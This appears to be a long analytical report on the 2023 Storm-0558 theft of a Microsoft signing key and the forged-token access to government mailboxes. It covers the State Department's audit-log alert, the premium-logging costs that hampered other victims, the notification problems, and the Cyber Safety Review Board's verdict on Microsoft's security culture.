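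At the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing, Smith gave another reason for the delay, which he said had surprised him more than anything else in the Board's report. He said that when he asked his staff about it, they told him the theory of the cause had changed, but not in a way that gave anyone "useful or actionable information". Representative Clay Higgins said he did not accept this as a thoroughly honest answer, and Smith replied that he had said the same thing inside the company.

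Later in the hearing, Smith conceded to Representative Eric Swalwell that Microsoft should have updated the post again. He said the company had updated it four times, which was "at least one time too few". The page has only one dated update, from 12 March 2024, so he may have been counting Microsoft's other posts about the intrusion.

The staff's argument is partly right. Microsoft had already blocked the key, and customers who learned that the dump was missing could not have made their mailboxes safer by changing a setting. Microsoft told them in the correction that they did not need to do anything more.

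The Board rejected the claim that the errors were immaterial, because customers also decide which data to entrust to a provider, how much to spend on their own monitoring and whether to use another company. The September post gave them the impression that Microsoft had identified the cause and repaired it. In fact, Microsoft had repaired faults on a route that the group might never have used. The Board was right to treat this as a substantial difference for a government department deciding whether to keep diplomats' mail on the service.

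### What customers had to go on

Customers could not have found the error themselves. The State Department had learned from its data-access log that someone was reading its mail, but no customer received records from the signing system, the debugging environment or the engineer's account. Even customers with the best available logs had to rely on Microsoft's explanation of how the key was lost.

News outlets also relied on Microsoft's post. ITPro's *Microsoft reveals 2021 crash dump led to US State Department hacks* presented the theory as a discovery in its headline. iTnews' *Crash log exposed Microsoft Outlook keys to threat actor* called the key in the dump and the compromised account "the root cause". These were fair summaries of the post, which was slightly more careful about the theft itself but stated as fact that the key was in the dump.

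The Board learned of the error because it could question Microsoft directly and ask again when the answers were incomplete. Microsoft did not know the true cause, so it was not hiding it from the Board, but it withheld from the public how uncertain it was. From November 2023 until March 2024, the Board knew that the published explanation was wrong, while most of Microsoft's customers had no way of knowing.

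Microsoft's later statements have been more guarded. In April 2025, Microsoft described new protections for its signing keys in *Securing our future* (2025), a progress report on its security programme. It wrote that they would help against the attack vectors "that we suspect the actor used" in 2023. Customers could learn from this that Microsoft had made its keys harder to steal, but they still had no confirmed account of how the group had stolen the earlier key.

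## What customers could see: the State Department's alert and the other victims' missing logs

No customer could have seen the theft of Microsoft's signing key, but in June 2023 the State Department noticed an unfamiliar application reading its diplomats' mail. State had paid extra for a log of such activity and had years of practice using it. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, few if any of the other victims had bought the same log. These victims learned of the intrusion from Microsoft and could check little of what the company told them.

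### What a MailItemsAccessed record contains

Exchange Online creates a MailItemsAccessed record when someone opens mail in a mailbox, whichever program they use. Microsoft's guidance for investigators distinguishes two kinds of access. In "sync" access, a desktop copy of Outlook downloads a whole folder. The record names only the folder, because listing every message would make the log enormous. Investigators therefore have to assume that the intruder has every message in that folder. In "bind" access, a program opens an individual message, and the record identifies that message. Exchange Online combines all the bind accesses in a two-minute period into one record.

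Storm-0558 used scripts to retrieve messages through Outlook Web Access (OWA). Only desktop Outlook produces sync records, so the group's activity should have appeared in the logs as bind access, with an identifier for each message.

Petri's *Interpreting the Office 365 MailItemsAccessed Audit Event* reproduces a record from April 2020. The table lists the record's main fields and what an investigator can learn from them.

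| Field | Value in the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 April 2020, 23:47 | Dates the access |
| Logon type | User | Separates the mailbox's owner from an administrator or a delegate |
| Folder | Inbox | Locates the mail |
| Access | Bind | Shows that a program opened individual messages |
| Client | Outlook for iOS | Identifies the program |
| Client IP | An internet address | Gives the apparent origin of the request |
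| Session | A long identifier | Helps to separate an intruder's activity from the owner's |
| Messages | One message identifier | Shows which message the program opened |

The records contain no subject lines or text, so an investigator has to look up each message by its identifier to find out what an intruder saw. They also identify the application that opened the mail. This became the crucial detail in State's case, because the user's name could not expose an intruder with a forged token.

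The log also had gaps. Exchange Online drops duplicate records of the same access within an hour unless a detail such as the IP address or session has changed. Microsoft's *Investigate compromised email accounts using Purview Audit (Premium)* describes a more serious gap. If a mailbox generated more than 1,000 of these records in less than 24 hours, Exchange Online stopped recording bind access to it for the next 24 hours. Microsoft said this affected fewer than 1% of mailboxes and warned that an intruder might have been active while recording was stopped. An intruder who triggered the limit could have read mail for a day without leaving records, although the burst of activity beforehand would have stood out to anyone watching.

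### How Big Yellow Taxi worked

State's security operations centre, which monitors its networks, had written its own alert rule for these records, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The team drew on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. It used the log to list every application that read mail in the department, and set alerts for anything out of the ordinary. It also compared how applications interacted with Exchange Online against their normal behaviour. An alert gave the analyst the application's identifier and other details about it, along with some context about the mailbox.

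Elastic, which makes security-monitoring software, publishes a simpler rule of the same kind, *M365 Exchange Mailbox Accessed by Unusual Client*. It raises an alert when the log shows a successful bind access by an application that is not on a list of known identifiers.

Suppose that the imaginary Harbour Ministry has a rule like this and that its list contains Outlook, the staff's phone app and an archiving program. On one morning, the log contains three records for Ana Ruiz's inbox:

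| Time | Application | On the list? | Alert? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Phone app | Yes | No | She is reading her mail |
| 09:40 | Scheduling program | No | Yes | The ministry bought the program last week |
| 10:15 | Application that nobody at the ministry uses for mail | No | Yes | An intruder is reading her mail |

The rule produces the same alert at 09:40 and 10:15. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to find out that the ministry recently bought a scheduling program and that nobody can account for the other application.

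Such rules often raise false alarms. Elastic warns that legitimate Microsoft or third-party applications can trigger them, as can people who switch mail programs or return from a long absence. It also advises analysts that an application that reads a very large number of mailboxes is probably harmless, which makes sense for something like an archiving program that covers a whole organisation. Storm-0558 did not fit that pattern, because it opened only a few of State's mailboxes.

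The Big Yellow Taxi alert had produced false alarms before. When it fired several times on 16 June, the activity could again have been taken as normal, and State classed it as a moderate-level event. State's security team investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft that day, a Friday. They worked through the holiday weekend with Microsoft's support and had confirmed by Monday that an intruder had opened six accounts.

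State's analysts quickly recognised that the owners of the affected mailboxes were supporting Blinken's coming trip to Beijing, which helped them interpret the alerts. An ordinary software fault would be unlikely to select those people. The log did not show their connection to the trip, and an analyst at Microsoft would have had no particular reason to know about it.

State also had CISA staff in the department, already searching its systems for intruders as part of a routine engagement it had requested. They switched to responding to the incident and began collecting data. A smaller organisation with the same log would probably have had much less expertise for interpreting the alert.

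Looking for unfamiliar applications would have been more reliable than looking for unfamiliar locations. The group sometimes used servers near its targets, which the Board thought was probably to blend in with legitimate activity. The application's identifier still looked wrong even when the internet address did not.

### The price of the log

State could build the rule because it had Microsoft's G5 licence for government agencies, which included the Purview Audit (Premium) service. Office 365 IT Pros' *Time to Review Mailbox Auditing Configurations* (2023) described this service as an attempt to make money from auditing, and identified MailItemsAccessed as the first event Microsoft reserved for it. Microsoft has since added MailItemsAccessed to its standard service, and CISA (2025) has published a guide to using it.

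For commercial customers, the equivalent of G5 was E5. Dark Reading's *Microsoft 'Logging Tax' Hinders Incident Response, Experts Warn* (2023) priced an Office 365 E5 licence at $38 per user per month and E3, the cheaper licence that many organisations used, at $23. An organisation with 1,000 employees would have paid an extra $180,000 a year for E5, though the higher price also bought other features.

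Some organisations bought the expensive licence for only part of their staff. Jake Williams, a security specialist, told Dark Reading that investigators could then see more of what had happened in some accounts than in others. Buying fewer of these licences might save money, but the organisation would have to guess whose mail an intruder would want.

Williams also said that premium logs alone would not have identified Storm-0558's activity specifically. The Board took a similar view, having heard that few organisations analysed the MailItemsAccessed log in detail because it was so large, and that smaller ones would find such analysis difficult. Many tenants with the right licence would probably have stored the evidence without noticing it. But once Microsoft warned them, they could have used the stored records to find out which messages the group had opened.

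### Could the group have avoided the log?

State's method would be of limited use against similar attacks if an intruder could read mail without creating these records. CISA tested this by imitating the group. It could not forge a token without the stolen key, so it generated tokens similar to the group's in OWA, then retrieved email through the same programming interface. Investigators later examined the group's tools and confirmed that CISA had accurately reproduced everything except the forgery.

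CISA concluded that the group could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed records. The test left out the forgery, but this does little to weaken the result, because an intruder forges the token before opening the mailbox and the log covers what happens after that. The test does not show that an intruder who reached the mail another way would also leave records.

State's alert depended on an application identifier that did not usually appear when someone read the department's mail. The Board, CISA and the FBI do not explain whether the group could have made its records look normal by using an identifier that State expected. If it could, the log would still have contained a record of every message, but a rule that only checked identifiers against a list would have missed the intrusion. State's comparison of each application's behaviour might have caught the difference.

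In their joint advisory of July 2023, CISA and the FBI said they knew of no other audit log or event that would have detected the activity. They must have meant logs available to customers, because evidence in Microsoft's internal records later exposed the forgery. The advisory recommended that customers tighten several settings to guard against less sophisticated intruders, but said these measures would not stop anyone using a stolen consumer key, as this attacker did.

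### Three conditions for detection by a tenant

State's success depended on three conditions, and a tenant that fails to meet any one of them will probably miss an attack of this kind:

1. The attack passes through an interface that writes a log.
2. The tenant receives that log.
3. The tenant has a baseline that makes the event stand out.

State could detect the intrusion partly because the group read mail through OWA, where each access produced a record. If the group had instead copied the mail from Microsoft's underlying storage, MailItemsAccessed might have shown nothing, since that log covers access by mail programs. The theft of the signing key took place outside every interface that State could monitor.

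State received the log because of its licence. A customer's licence also determined whether Microsoft created the records at all, which became a serious problem for other victims. State developed the baseline itself. Microsoft supplied the records but could not tell State which applications State's employees had good reason to use.

These conditions let State see unusual access to its mail, but not the forged token that made it possible. Malware on a diplomat's laptop, a stolen password or an unapproved program could have produced a similar alert. State could determine which mailboxes the intruder had opened, but it needed Microsoft to explain how the intruder had got in and to shut off the access.

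Stopping the intrusion took longer than detecting it. State told the FBI on 21 June that the intruder had been in its mailboxes between 13 and 20 June. These dates mean the intrusion began at least two days before State detected it and was still going on the day after State confirmed it. The Board's wider investigation found that the group had access to some victims' mailboxes for at least six weeks.

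State's log did not immediately reveal every compromised account either. After the first six, State found six more between 21 and 24 June, and a thirteenth only through analysis of a server the group had rented from an American hosting company. The government had obtained a copy of the server's disk through a legal order on 21 June. The Board does not explain why State's search had missed this account. A cheaper licence on that mailbox or the cap on daily records could have caused the gap, but there is no evidence that either did.

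Reuters and CNN reported ten State Department accounts, while the Board reported thirteen. Both counts may be right, since the press counted accounts from which the group stole emails and the Board counted every account the group accessed. CNN's report, which ABC 17 News carried, said the stolen emails included travel itineraries.

A customer found the intrusion before Microsoft did. At the June 2024 hearing, Microsoft's Brad Smith defended this, saying "That's the way it should work" and adding that no single organisation could see everything (Insurance Journal, 2024). Representative Bennie Thompson replied that the government paid Microsoft to find the culprits.

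Smith had a point about the baseline, since State knew its applications and staff better than Microsoft did. But his argument works only if customers have the necessary logs. In 2023 Microsoft charged extra for the one log known to have exposed this attack, so most of the customers Smith's system depended on could not have contributed.

### Finding the cause, 16 to 26 June

Microsoft's Detection and Response Team began investigating on 16 June, using its normal procedures. The team soon linked the activity to Storm-0558 by the group's servers and methods, and found that the group was reading mail through OWA. The team assumed that the group was stealing genuine tokens, most probably with malware on State's devices.

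This was a sensible first guess. According to Microsoft's July 2023 analysis, the group had a history of phishing, stealing login details and reusing stolen tokens. Microsoft had not previously seen it use a stolen signing key to forge tokens for customers' mail. So identifying the group correctly may have made the wrong explanation more convincing.

A stolen token and a forged one would look the same in the State Department's log. Microsoft's analysts needed the company's internal records of issued tokens to tell them apart, and they did not identify the forgery until 26 June.

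If malware was stealing tokens, victims needed to find and clean the infected devices, but that would not help if someone was forging tokens elsewhere. In that case, Microsoft had to block the key.

Microsoft notified the first British victim on 19 June, a week before it discovered that the group was forging tokens. Microsoft's initial advice led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to suspect that the group was stealing tokens from devices, particularly Apple devices running iOS. The NCSC spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, which was fruitless because the group forged its tokens without needing the devices.

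The NCSC also had to decide whether to shut down the compromised systems. Shutting them down might have stopped further theft, but leaving them running let its investigators study the intrusion and check that the group could not return if its countermeasures failed. The decision was harder because the NCSC had no reliable explanation of how the group was getting in. By the second week Microsoft had revoked the key, and the NCSC turned to working out what the group had stolen.

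Commerce collected its affected users' devices too, after Microsoft notified it on 23 June. The Board does not say whether Microsoft had advised Commerce to do so, but according to the Board, victims and investigators in general spent significant time on the possibility of stolen tokens.

Microsoft was more cautious with CISA. It did not know the cause and was reluctant to share data until it was more certain, so CISA approached Microsoft first and described its own work. Microsoft then confirmed that it had seen CISA imitating the attack in a test tenant. It had missed the original intrusion but was by then watching closely enough to notice the imitation. It later gave CISA detailed briefings and limited access to its evidence about the group's servers.

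Microsoft's early theory led the NCSC to collect phones, but saying nothing would have left the British victims with even less information. The Board's report does not include Microsoft's wording, so it is unclear how firmly the company presented the theory. A warning that the cause was still unknown might have led the NCSC to collect fewer devices and press Microsoft sooner for its records of issued tokens.

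### What the other victims could check

Most victims had no alert of their own and no past records of access to their mail. The table compares the State Department with three other victims whose investigations became public.

| Victim | Source of first warning | Past MailItemsAccessed records | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Its own analysts, 15–16 June | Yes | Most of the affected mailboxes, and unusual access by an application |
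| British organisations | Microsoft, from 19 June | No | Could not verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity |
| Commerce | Microsoft, 23 June | No | Only a partial picture, from data that Microsoft selected |
| A human rights organisation | Microsoft, late June | No | Nothing that confirmed the intrusion |

The human rights organisation was a client of the security company Volexity. After Microsoft told the organisation that an intruder had compromised an employee's email, Volexity examined everything it could find about the account. "We couldn't turn up anything," said Steven Adair, Volexity's president (Insurance Journal, 2023). The organisation had the E3 licence, which did not include MailItemsAccessed logs. In comments quoted by SC Media, Adair called the incident "invisible to us" with the data available.

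Volexity investigated Microsoft accounts frequently, so the organisation had expertise that many victims lacked. Volexity's failure to find anything is good evidence that the missing log was the obstacle. It also shows that a clean result was weak evidence that an E3 customer had not been breached. Without Microsoft's warning, the same search would have given the organisation no reason to suspect an intrusion.

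Commerce had more influence with Microsoft but also struggled to get the logs it needed. When Microsoft notified the department on 23 June, Commerce's security team immediately called CISA and asked Microsoft for the relevant logs. Microsoft supplied some data and turned on the premium logging, but this recorded only new activity, and Commerce needed to know what had happened earlier.

Microsoft could not supply the missing records because it had not collected them for customers without the premium licence. If it had kept every tenant's records and charged only for access, Commerce could have obtained them once it knew there was a problem. The cheaper licence was therefore a worse bargain than it appeared, because buying the premium one after the attack could not recover evidence that had never been collected.

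According to CISA and the FBI, a federal rule required government agencies to keep Microsoft audit logs for at least 12 months in readily available storage and another 18 months in an archive. But agencies without the premium licence had no MailItemsAccessed records to keep.

Microsoft told Commerce that some of what it knew came from additional logging available to its internal teams. Commerce asked for those logs so it could make its own assessment and check whether the group had reached the department's bureaus. Microsoft gave Commerce parts of its audit logs and a list of internet addresses to search for. The Board found that this incomplete data limited the department's ability to assess the damage.

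Commerce depended on Microsoft to learn when the intrusion began. Microsoft first reported that the group had accessed and taken the department's data on 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed that the first access was on 6 June. From the original date, Commerce would have believed that the intrusion began only two days before it received the warning, and after Microsoft had started investigating. The corrected date meant that the group had been reading Commerce's mail for more than a week before State raised the alarm.

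The Board does not say where the earlier date came from. Microsoft evidently had some record of the access on 6 June, even though it had not kept the premium log for Commerce. The correction was useful, but Commerce could not independently check whether the access began on 6 June or whether that was only the earliest trace Microsoft had found.

While it waited for answers, Commerce suspended use of affected mailboxes. It also set up its monitoring systems to look for signs of related activity and shared those settings with its bureaus. These steps could help it notice if the group returned, but they could not recover the missing logs.

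The British victims also lacked the enhanced logging, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) could not properly verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. When Microsoft added to its first list of British victims, the NCSC had no records of its own to check whether the list was now complete.

### When the intrusion began

Microsoft's published start date for the whole campaign, 15 May 2023, is uncertain for a similar reason. It is based on logs that normally went back only 30 days. When Microsoft opened its investigation on 16 June, those logs would normally have gone back to 17 May, two days after the published start.

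The Board reports some evidence that the breach began in mid-May. Microsoft reviewed logs from that month and concluded that the first malicious activity came a few days after the group set up its servers. This would make sense if the logs included a quiet period before the group began reading mail. However, the same part of the Board's report says that the group set up its first identified server and gained access to mailboxes on the same day, 15 May.

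Microsoft's July analysis makes an earlier start seem more plausible. Microsoft wrote that the group "shifted" to a new set of dedicated servers for using tokens as early as 15 May, which implies that it had previously worked from somewhere else. Microsoft does not say whether that earlier work included reading customers' mail. The most cautious reading is that the group was in some mailboxes by mid-May and that nobody can rule out an earlier date.

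Most tenants could not narrow down when the group had started reading their mail. Organisations with their own MailItemsAccessed records from April could have searched them for the same application, but the rest had to accept Microsoft's date or assume that the group might have read their mail for longer.

### Telling the victims

Few victims had useful logs, so only Microsoft could identify most of them. Those victims learned of the intrusion only if Microsoft's message reached the right person and that person believed it.

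Microsoft began notifying organisations around 19 June and individuals around 4 July. In its first public notice, on 11 July, it said it had contacted all the targeted or compromised organisations through their administrators, and that anyone it had not contacted appeared to be unaffected. The notice addressed organisations, but people with personal accounts could easily have thought it covered them too. Someone who had deleted Microsoft's warning as spam would then have had reason to think they were safe.

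Microsoft gave the FBI a list of affected American accounts on 10 July, and by 25 July the FBI had identified nearly all of their owners. Some did not know that anyone had read their email. Microsoft had sent warnings by text message, email to recovery accounts and pop-ups in its authenticator app, but some recipients took them for spam and ignored them. The FBI began by notifying officials with the most sensitive information, then arranged to notify every account owner it had identified.

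Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Armed Services Committee and the House Taiwan Caucus, nearly dismissed the first warning he noticed, an email from Microsoft prompting him to change his password. He thought it looked strange and possibly fraudulent, so he changed the password without using the link. About a month later, the FBI told him that intruders had compromised his personal email, but that his devices were secure and he had done nothing wrong.

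Bacon's caution was sensible. Storm-0558 had turned to phishing when its forged tokens stopped working, to try to get back into mailboxes it had already read, so victims had good reason to distrust an unexpected message about account security. Changing a password also does not stop someone with a forged token, and Bacon could not have learned from the request that the fault lay with Microsoft. Microsoft later sent him a fuller explanation, but gave him no other advice on protecting the account.

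In Britain, Microsoft sent individual notifications to 63 high-profile people between 4 and 14 July. The NCSC worried that some recipients would ignore them, even though the intrusion was by then becoming widely known. It briefed the most sensitive victims individually and asked them what the group might have taken from their mail. Without logs good enough to list the messages the group had opened, investigators had to rely on what people remembered having in their mailboxes.

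Organisations also complained about communication. The Board found that Microsoft had publicly named Commerce as a victim on 11 July without warning the department. Commerce had known about the intrusion for more than two weeks but had no chance to prepare its staff or the organisations it worked with for the announcement.

Microsoft's contracts and legal obligations also limited what it could tell the authorities about victims who had not consented. The NCSC eventually obtained the identities of British victims, but the process was difficult and slow.

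Government employees' personal accounts were especially difficult to handle, because an employer does not ordinarily have a right to know about its employees' private email, and a provider that disclosed such details freely would create privacy problems. But the group had probably chosen many of these people because of their work, and their agencies wanted to help them. Microsoft initially could not give the agencies their employees' names and recommended that the government obtain a warrant. The Board found that this delayed help for the people affected. Without the names, the agencies could not warn employees whose private mail the group had read.

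## The Cyber Safety Review Board's verdict on Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in March 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". The evidence for the first conclusion is strong, because any one of several changes would have kept the group out of government mail or exposed it sooner. The second conclusion is broader and concerns how the company made decisions. Some of the Board's seven grounds for it are much stronger than others.

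### Who sat on the Board and how it worked

President Joe Biden ordered the Board's creation in 2021, and its first members took office in February 2022. It was loosely modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, as *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Jeff Greene, 2025) explains. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Board could not choose its own cases and that only the president, the secretary of homeland security or the director of CISA could assign one. Its first two reviews covered a flaw in the Log4j software and a hacking group called Lapsus$. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced the Microsoft review on 11 August 2023 and widened it to cover how cloud providers in general handled identity.

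Twelve members took part, eight of them federal officials from the Departments of Homeland Security, Justice and Defense, the White House's cyber and budget offices, CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). Robert Silvers, the under secretary for policy at Homeland Security, was the chair. The other four members were Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, Jerry Davis of Truist Bank, Chris Novak of Verizon and Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security. Alperovitch was the deputy chair. These four did not represent their employers.

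The 20 organisations that briefed the Board included five large cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle), security firms such as CrowdStrike, Mandiant and Wiz, the main American victims, and government agencies from the United States, Britain and Canada. CISA, the FBI and the NSA gave evidence and had officials on the Board. Those officials knew the subject well, but their presence made the Board less independent of the government's response than an outside inquiry would have been.

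Cooperation with the Board was voluntary because it could not issue subpoenas. The Board wrote that Microsoft had cooperated fully and that it believed the company had answered every question to the best of its ability.

### Seven grounds for a judgement about culture

A chain of errors can occur even in a well-run company, so to show that Microsoft's culture was at fault, the Board needed evidence that the company repeatedly gave security too little weight, preferably in different parts of the business. The table lists the Board's grounds in the order the Board gave them.

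| Ground | What supports a claim about culture | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable errors let the intrusion succeed | Microsoft chose to stop rotating keys and left the old one valid | The missing issuer check could be one team's misunderstanding |
| A customer found the intrusion | Microsoft had no working alarm for forged tokens | Any provider can miss a skilled intruder |
| Other providers had controls that Microsoft lacked | The protections were feasible, and competitors had built them | The evidence comes largely from those competitors |
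| Microsoft missed a compromised laptop at a company it had bought | The failure was in a separate process, for acquisitions | It was one device, with no proven link to the stolen key |
| Microsoft was slow to correct its explanation of the theft | Microsoft knew about the error and chose to wait | It concerns candour more than engineering |
| Russian intruders entered Microsoft's systems soon afterwards | A different attacker succeeded against other systems | The Board did not investigate that intrusion |
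| Microsoft's products are critical to the country | A higher standard of security is justified | It is a standard for judging Microsoft, not evidence of how it behaved |

Microsoft's decision to stop rotating keys is the most telling of its errors because it was deliberate, whereas developers at any company can misunderstand a code library. Stopping rotation reduced the risk of another outage but left the security risk in place. The Board called this a troubling example of decision-making that did not match the threat.

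The Board found that all the other major providers had worked to address the theft of signing keys after the Aurora and RSA intrusions, so Microsoft's failure did not reflect the state of the art. Google had a stronger incentive than most because Aurora had struck its own network, but Microsoft had the same public warning.

The Board conceded that any one of the failings "might be understandable" and based its conclusion on the combination. That reasoning depends on the failings being reasonably independent, and some were not. The halted key rotation, the unfinished automation and the missing key-age alerts all belonged to the consumer key system, so they are closer to one failing than to three. But the issuer check, the laptop from an acquired company and the delayed correction involved other kinds of work, so one careless team is unlikely to explain all the failings.

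The report contains little direct evidence of what people inside Microsoft thought or were told. It gives no figures for security spending and quotes no internal documents from the years in question. The Board inferred Microsoft's culture from the results of that culture. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, submitted more direct evidence at the committee's hearing in June 2024. It was a ProPublica article in which a whistleblower said that Microsoft's leadership had been warned about a flaw in one of its login products before outside researchers reported it in 2017. Thompson said that Microsoft did not fix the flaw and that Russian hackers used it in the SolarWinds campaign of 2020. The account comes from one former insider, but it describes a choice between security and other priorities that the Board mostly had to infer.

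The available evidence supports the Board's conclusion about Microsoft's culture well, but that conclusion is less certain than its finding that the intrusion was preventable. The main evidence about culture is the key rotation decision, the comparison with competitors and the delayed correction.

### The Russian intrusion of January 2024

In January 2024, while the Board was still working, Microsoft disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had read email from highly sensitive corporate accounts. The US government attributes the group's activity to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. Nearly two months later, Microsoft said the group had also accessed some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems.

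The Board said that the Midnight Blizzard intrusion was outside the scope of its review. It used the disclosures only as supporting evidence, and was troubled that a second state had got in within months of the first. The evidence is useful because Midnight Blizzard had no part in the theft of the 2016 key. Bad luck in one ageing system would not explain both the Chinese intrusion and the Russian break-in to executives' email.

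The timing of the Russian attack makes it weaker evidence about whether Microsoft was improving. Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, only in November 2023, and two months is a short time to repair a network of that size. Thompson told the House committee that the Russian group had used unsophisticated tactics, and that basic tools Microsoft had not switched on would have stopped the attack. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, largely conceded the point in his written testimony, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), writing that stronger steps would have prevented both the Chinese and the Russian attacks.

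### Which single change would have mattered

The Board named several changes that would have changed the outcome. The table lists these and two more that follow from the Board's findings: better records of access to keys and a check on the laptop from the acquired company.

| Change | Probable effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft retires the 2016 key, by hand, automatically or after an age alert | Prevents the intrusion with this key | The group might have stolen a newer key |
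| Exchange Online checks that the key may sign for the issuer | Narrows the intrusion to consumer accounts | The 503 personal accounts stay exposed |
| Microsoft sets an alarm for tokens that its own system did not make | Exposes or stops the intrusion | The group might learn to imitate genuine tokens |
| Microsoft keeps full records of access to its signing keys | Could expose the theft before anyone forges a token | Somebody has to analyse the records |
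| Microsoft finds the compromised laptop before connecting it | Prevents the 2021 intrusion | Prevents the 2023 intrusion only if the key was lost in 2021 |

Retiring the key is the best candidate for a single change that would have prevented the breach, because it required no new technology and Microsoft had already set a date for it. The issuer check alone would not have stopped the group from reading senior officials' personal mailboxes, which would still have been a serious case of espionage.

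The Board thought Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion "all on its own" if it had had an alarm for forged tokens. It had no such alarm, and the State Department discovered the intrusion instead. If State had bought the cheaper licence, the group might have gone on reading mail for much longer.

### The controls that other providers used

The Board listed eight controls and said that at least one major provider already used each of them.

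| Control | How it works | Microsoft's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded ("stateful") tokens | The provider stores a record of every token it issues and consults the record before granting access | Its mail service accepted tokens that its identity system had never issued |
| Automatic key rotation | Software replaces keys often, perhaps monthly, and staff monitor the process | A key from 2016 still worked in 2023 |
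| Keys per customer | Each key can sign for only one tenant | One key opened mailboxes at 22 organisations |
| Bound tokens | A token works only for a particular request or session | Anyone who held a token could use it |
| Common code libraries | All the provider's services check tokens with the same code | Different libraries made correct checks harder and repairs slower |
| Isolated key storage | Separate systems, often special hardware, hold the keys and release them as rarely as possible | The key escaped by an unknown route |
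| Linkable tokens | Logs connect each token to the sign-in that produced it | Customers could not trace how the group's tokens were related |
| Marker data | The provider puts details of its own in genuine tokens | No alarm distinguished forged tokens from genuine ones |

Recording every token issued is the most direct defence against a thief who holds the signing key. Suppose the imaginary Harbour Ministry's provider issues tokens 501 to 540 and stores each number with the user's name. A thief forges a token for Ana Ruiz and numbers it 541. The signature is valid, but the mail service refuses the token because the provider has no record of that number. If the thief uses 512 instead, the service refuses it because that token belongs to another employee. The thief would need to steal one of Ana Ruiz's genuine tokens as well as the key.

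After Aurora, Google rebuilt its identity system to rely on recorded tokens as far as possible. It gives each credential a unique identifier and stores it in a database, so it can later confirm that it issued the credential. Google shortened how long unrecorded tokens stay valid, which gives an intruder less time to find and use an active key. It also automated key rotation where it could and required hardware-backed login for the staff who run these systems. The Board noted that other companies' applications cannot use the recording method when they rely on a provider's identity system, as they do with "Login with Microsoft" and similar services.

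Amazon Web Services avoids general-purpose tokens in the system that the Board described. Each user or role has a secret, but that secret never signs a request directly. The system derives a narrower key from it and signs each request separately:

user's secret → derived signing key → signature on one request

Someone who intercepts a signed request can repeat only that same action, and Amazon designs the actions so that repeating them is safe. In Oracle's cloud, each tenant signs every request with its own key pair and sends it over an encrypted connection. A key stolen from one tenant should therefore be useless against another.

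These designs fit some services better than others. Programs can automatically sign the requests they send to Amazon's computing platform, but Exchange Online also had to admit people who opened their mail in a browser. The Board acknowledged that providers need different architectures. It showed that each of the three competitors had an important defence that Microsoft lacked, but it did not show that any of them had all eight.

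Some of the controls would also have done less against Storm-0558 than the list implies. Binding a token to a session stops an attacker from using a copied token, but an attacker with the signing key may be able to make a new token bound to their own session. In 2023, binding would mainly have helped investigators, who could have ruled out token theft sooner. It might have helped more in 2021, when the group captured an engineer's token and replayed it.

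Keys per customer have a similar weakness, because they protect tenants only if every service checks which tenant a key belongs to, and Exchange Online failed at this kind of check. Marker data is useful until an intruder notices and copies it, so the Board recommended it as an early warning rather than a barrier. The Board accepted that special hardware for isolated storage may be impractical at very large scale but thought the principle still applied.

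### Objections to the verdict

The comparison with other providers is the part of the report most open to challenge. The details about Google, Amazon and Oracle come from briefings by those companies, which all compete with Microsoft. The Board does not report testing their systems, and it recommended that CISA begin checking each year which controls the major providers use. Smith told the House committee that he did not believe the Board had shared the competitors' accounts with Microsoft, though he was not certain. The Board cites only Google and an unnamed source for its claim that providers changed their systems because of Aurora.

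Microsoft weakened this objection by adopting many of the same controls. Smith's written testimony lists automatic rotation, common libraries, hardware storage for keys and proprietary data in tokens as work in progress. A company under political pressure might accept an unfair comparison, but would have little reason to spend engineers' time on controls it thought pointless. The Board also learned of Microsoft's basic errors from Microsoft itself, so it did not need the comparison with competitors to establish them.

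About a quarter of the report's 179 footnotes read only "Anonymized". Readers cannot judge those sources, and some of them support important claims, including that the intrusion may have begun before 15 May and that few if any other victims had the premium log. But the report cites Microsoft's own briefings for its accounts of the halted key rotation and the failure to update the code libraries. The anonymous sources therefore leave more doubt about the details of the intrusion than about whether it could have been prevented.

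Hindsight is a harder problem, because once investigators know which key a thief stole, the steps that would have protected it look obvious. Smith wrote that attackers had targeted resources on Microsoft's network more than 80 million times in 18 months, and the Board examined in depth one of the very few attacks that worked. The Board did not try to estimate how many other old systems needed attention in 2021, or what Microsoft would have had to postpone to deal with them. Key rotation had also just contributed to a major outage, so pausing it temporarily was defensible.

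But the Board's main criticisms rest on what Microsoft knew before the intrusion. By May 2023, it already had a retirement date for the key, a plan to automate rotation and written instructions to check the issuer. The hindsight objection is stronger against the suggestion that Microsoft should have built an alarm for forged tokens, because it had not previously seen this group forge tokens to access customers' mail.

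The Board had no subpoena power, so it could not demand internal emails or check whether Microsoft had given it everything relevant. Missing evidence could have made the verdict too harsh or too lenient, but Microsoft had an incentive to volunteer anything that helped its case. At the hearing, Smith warned that the next company invited to cooperate might be less willing to share information. Thompson countered that any refusal to cooperate would hasten proposals to give the Board greater powers.

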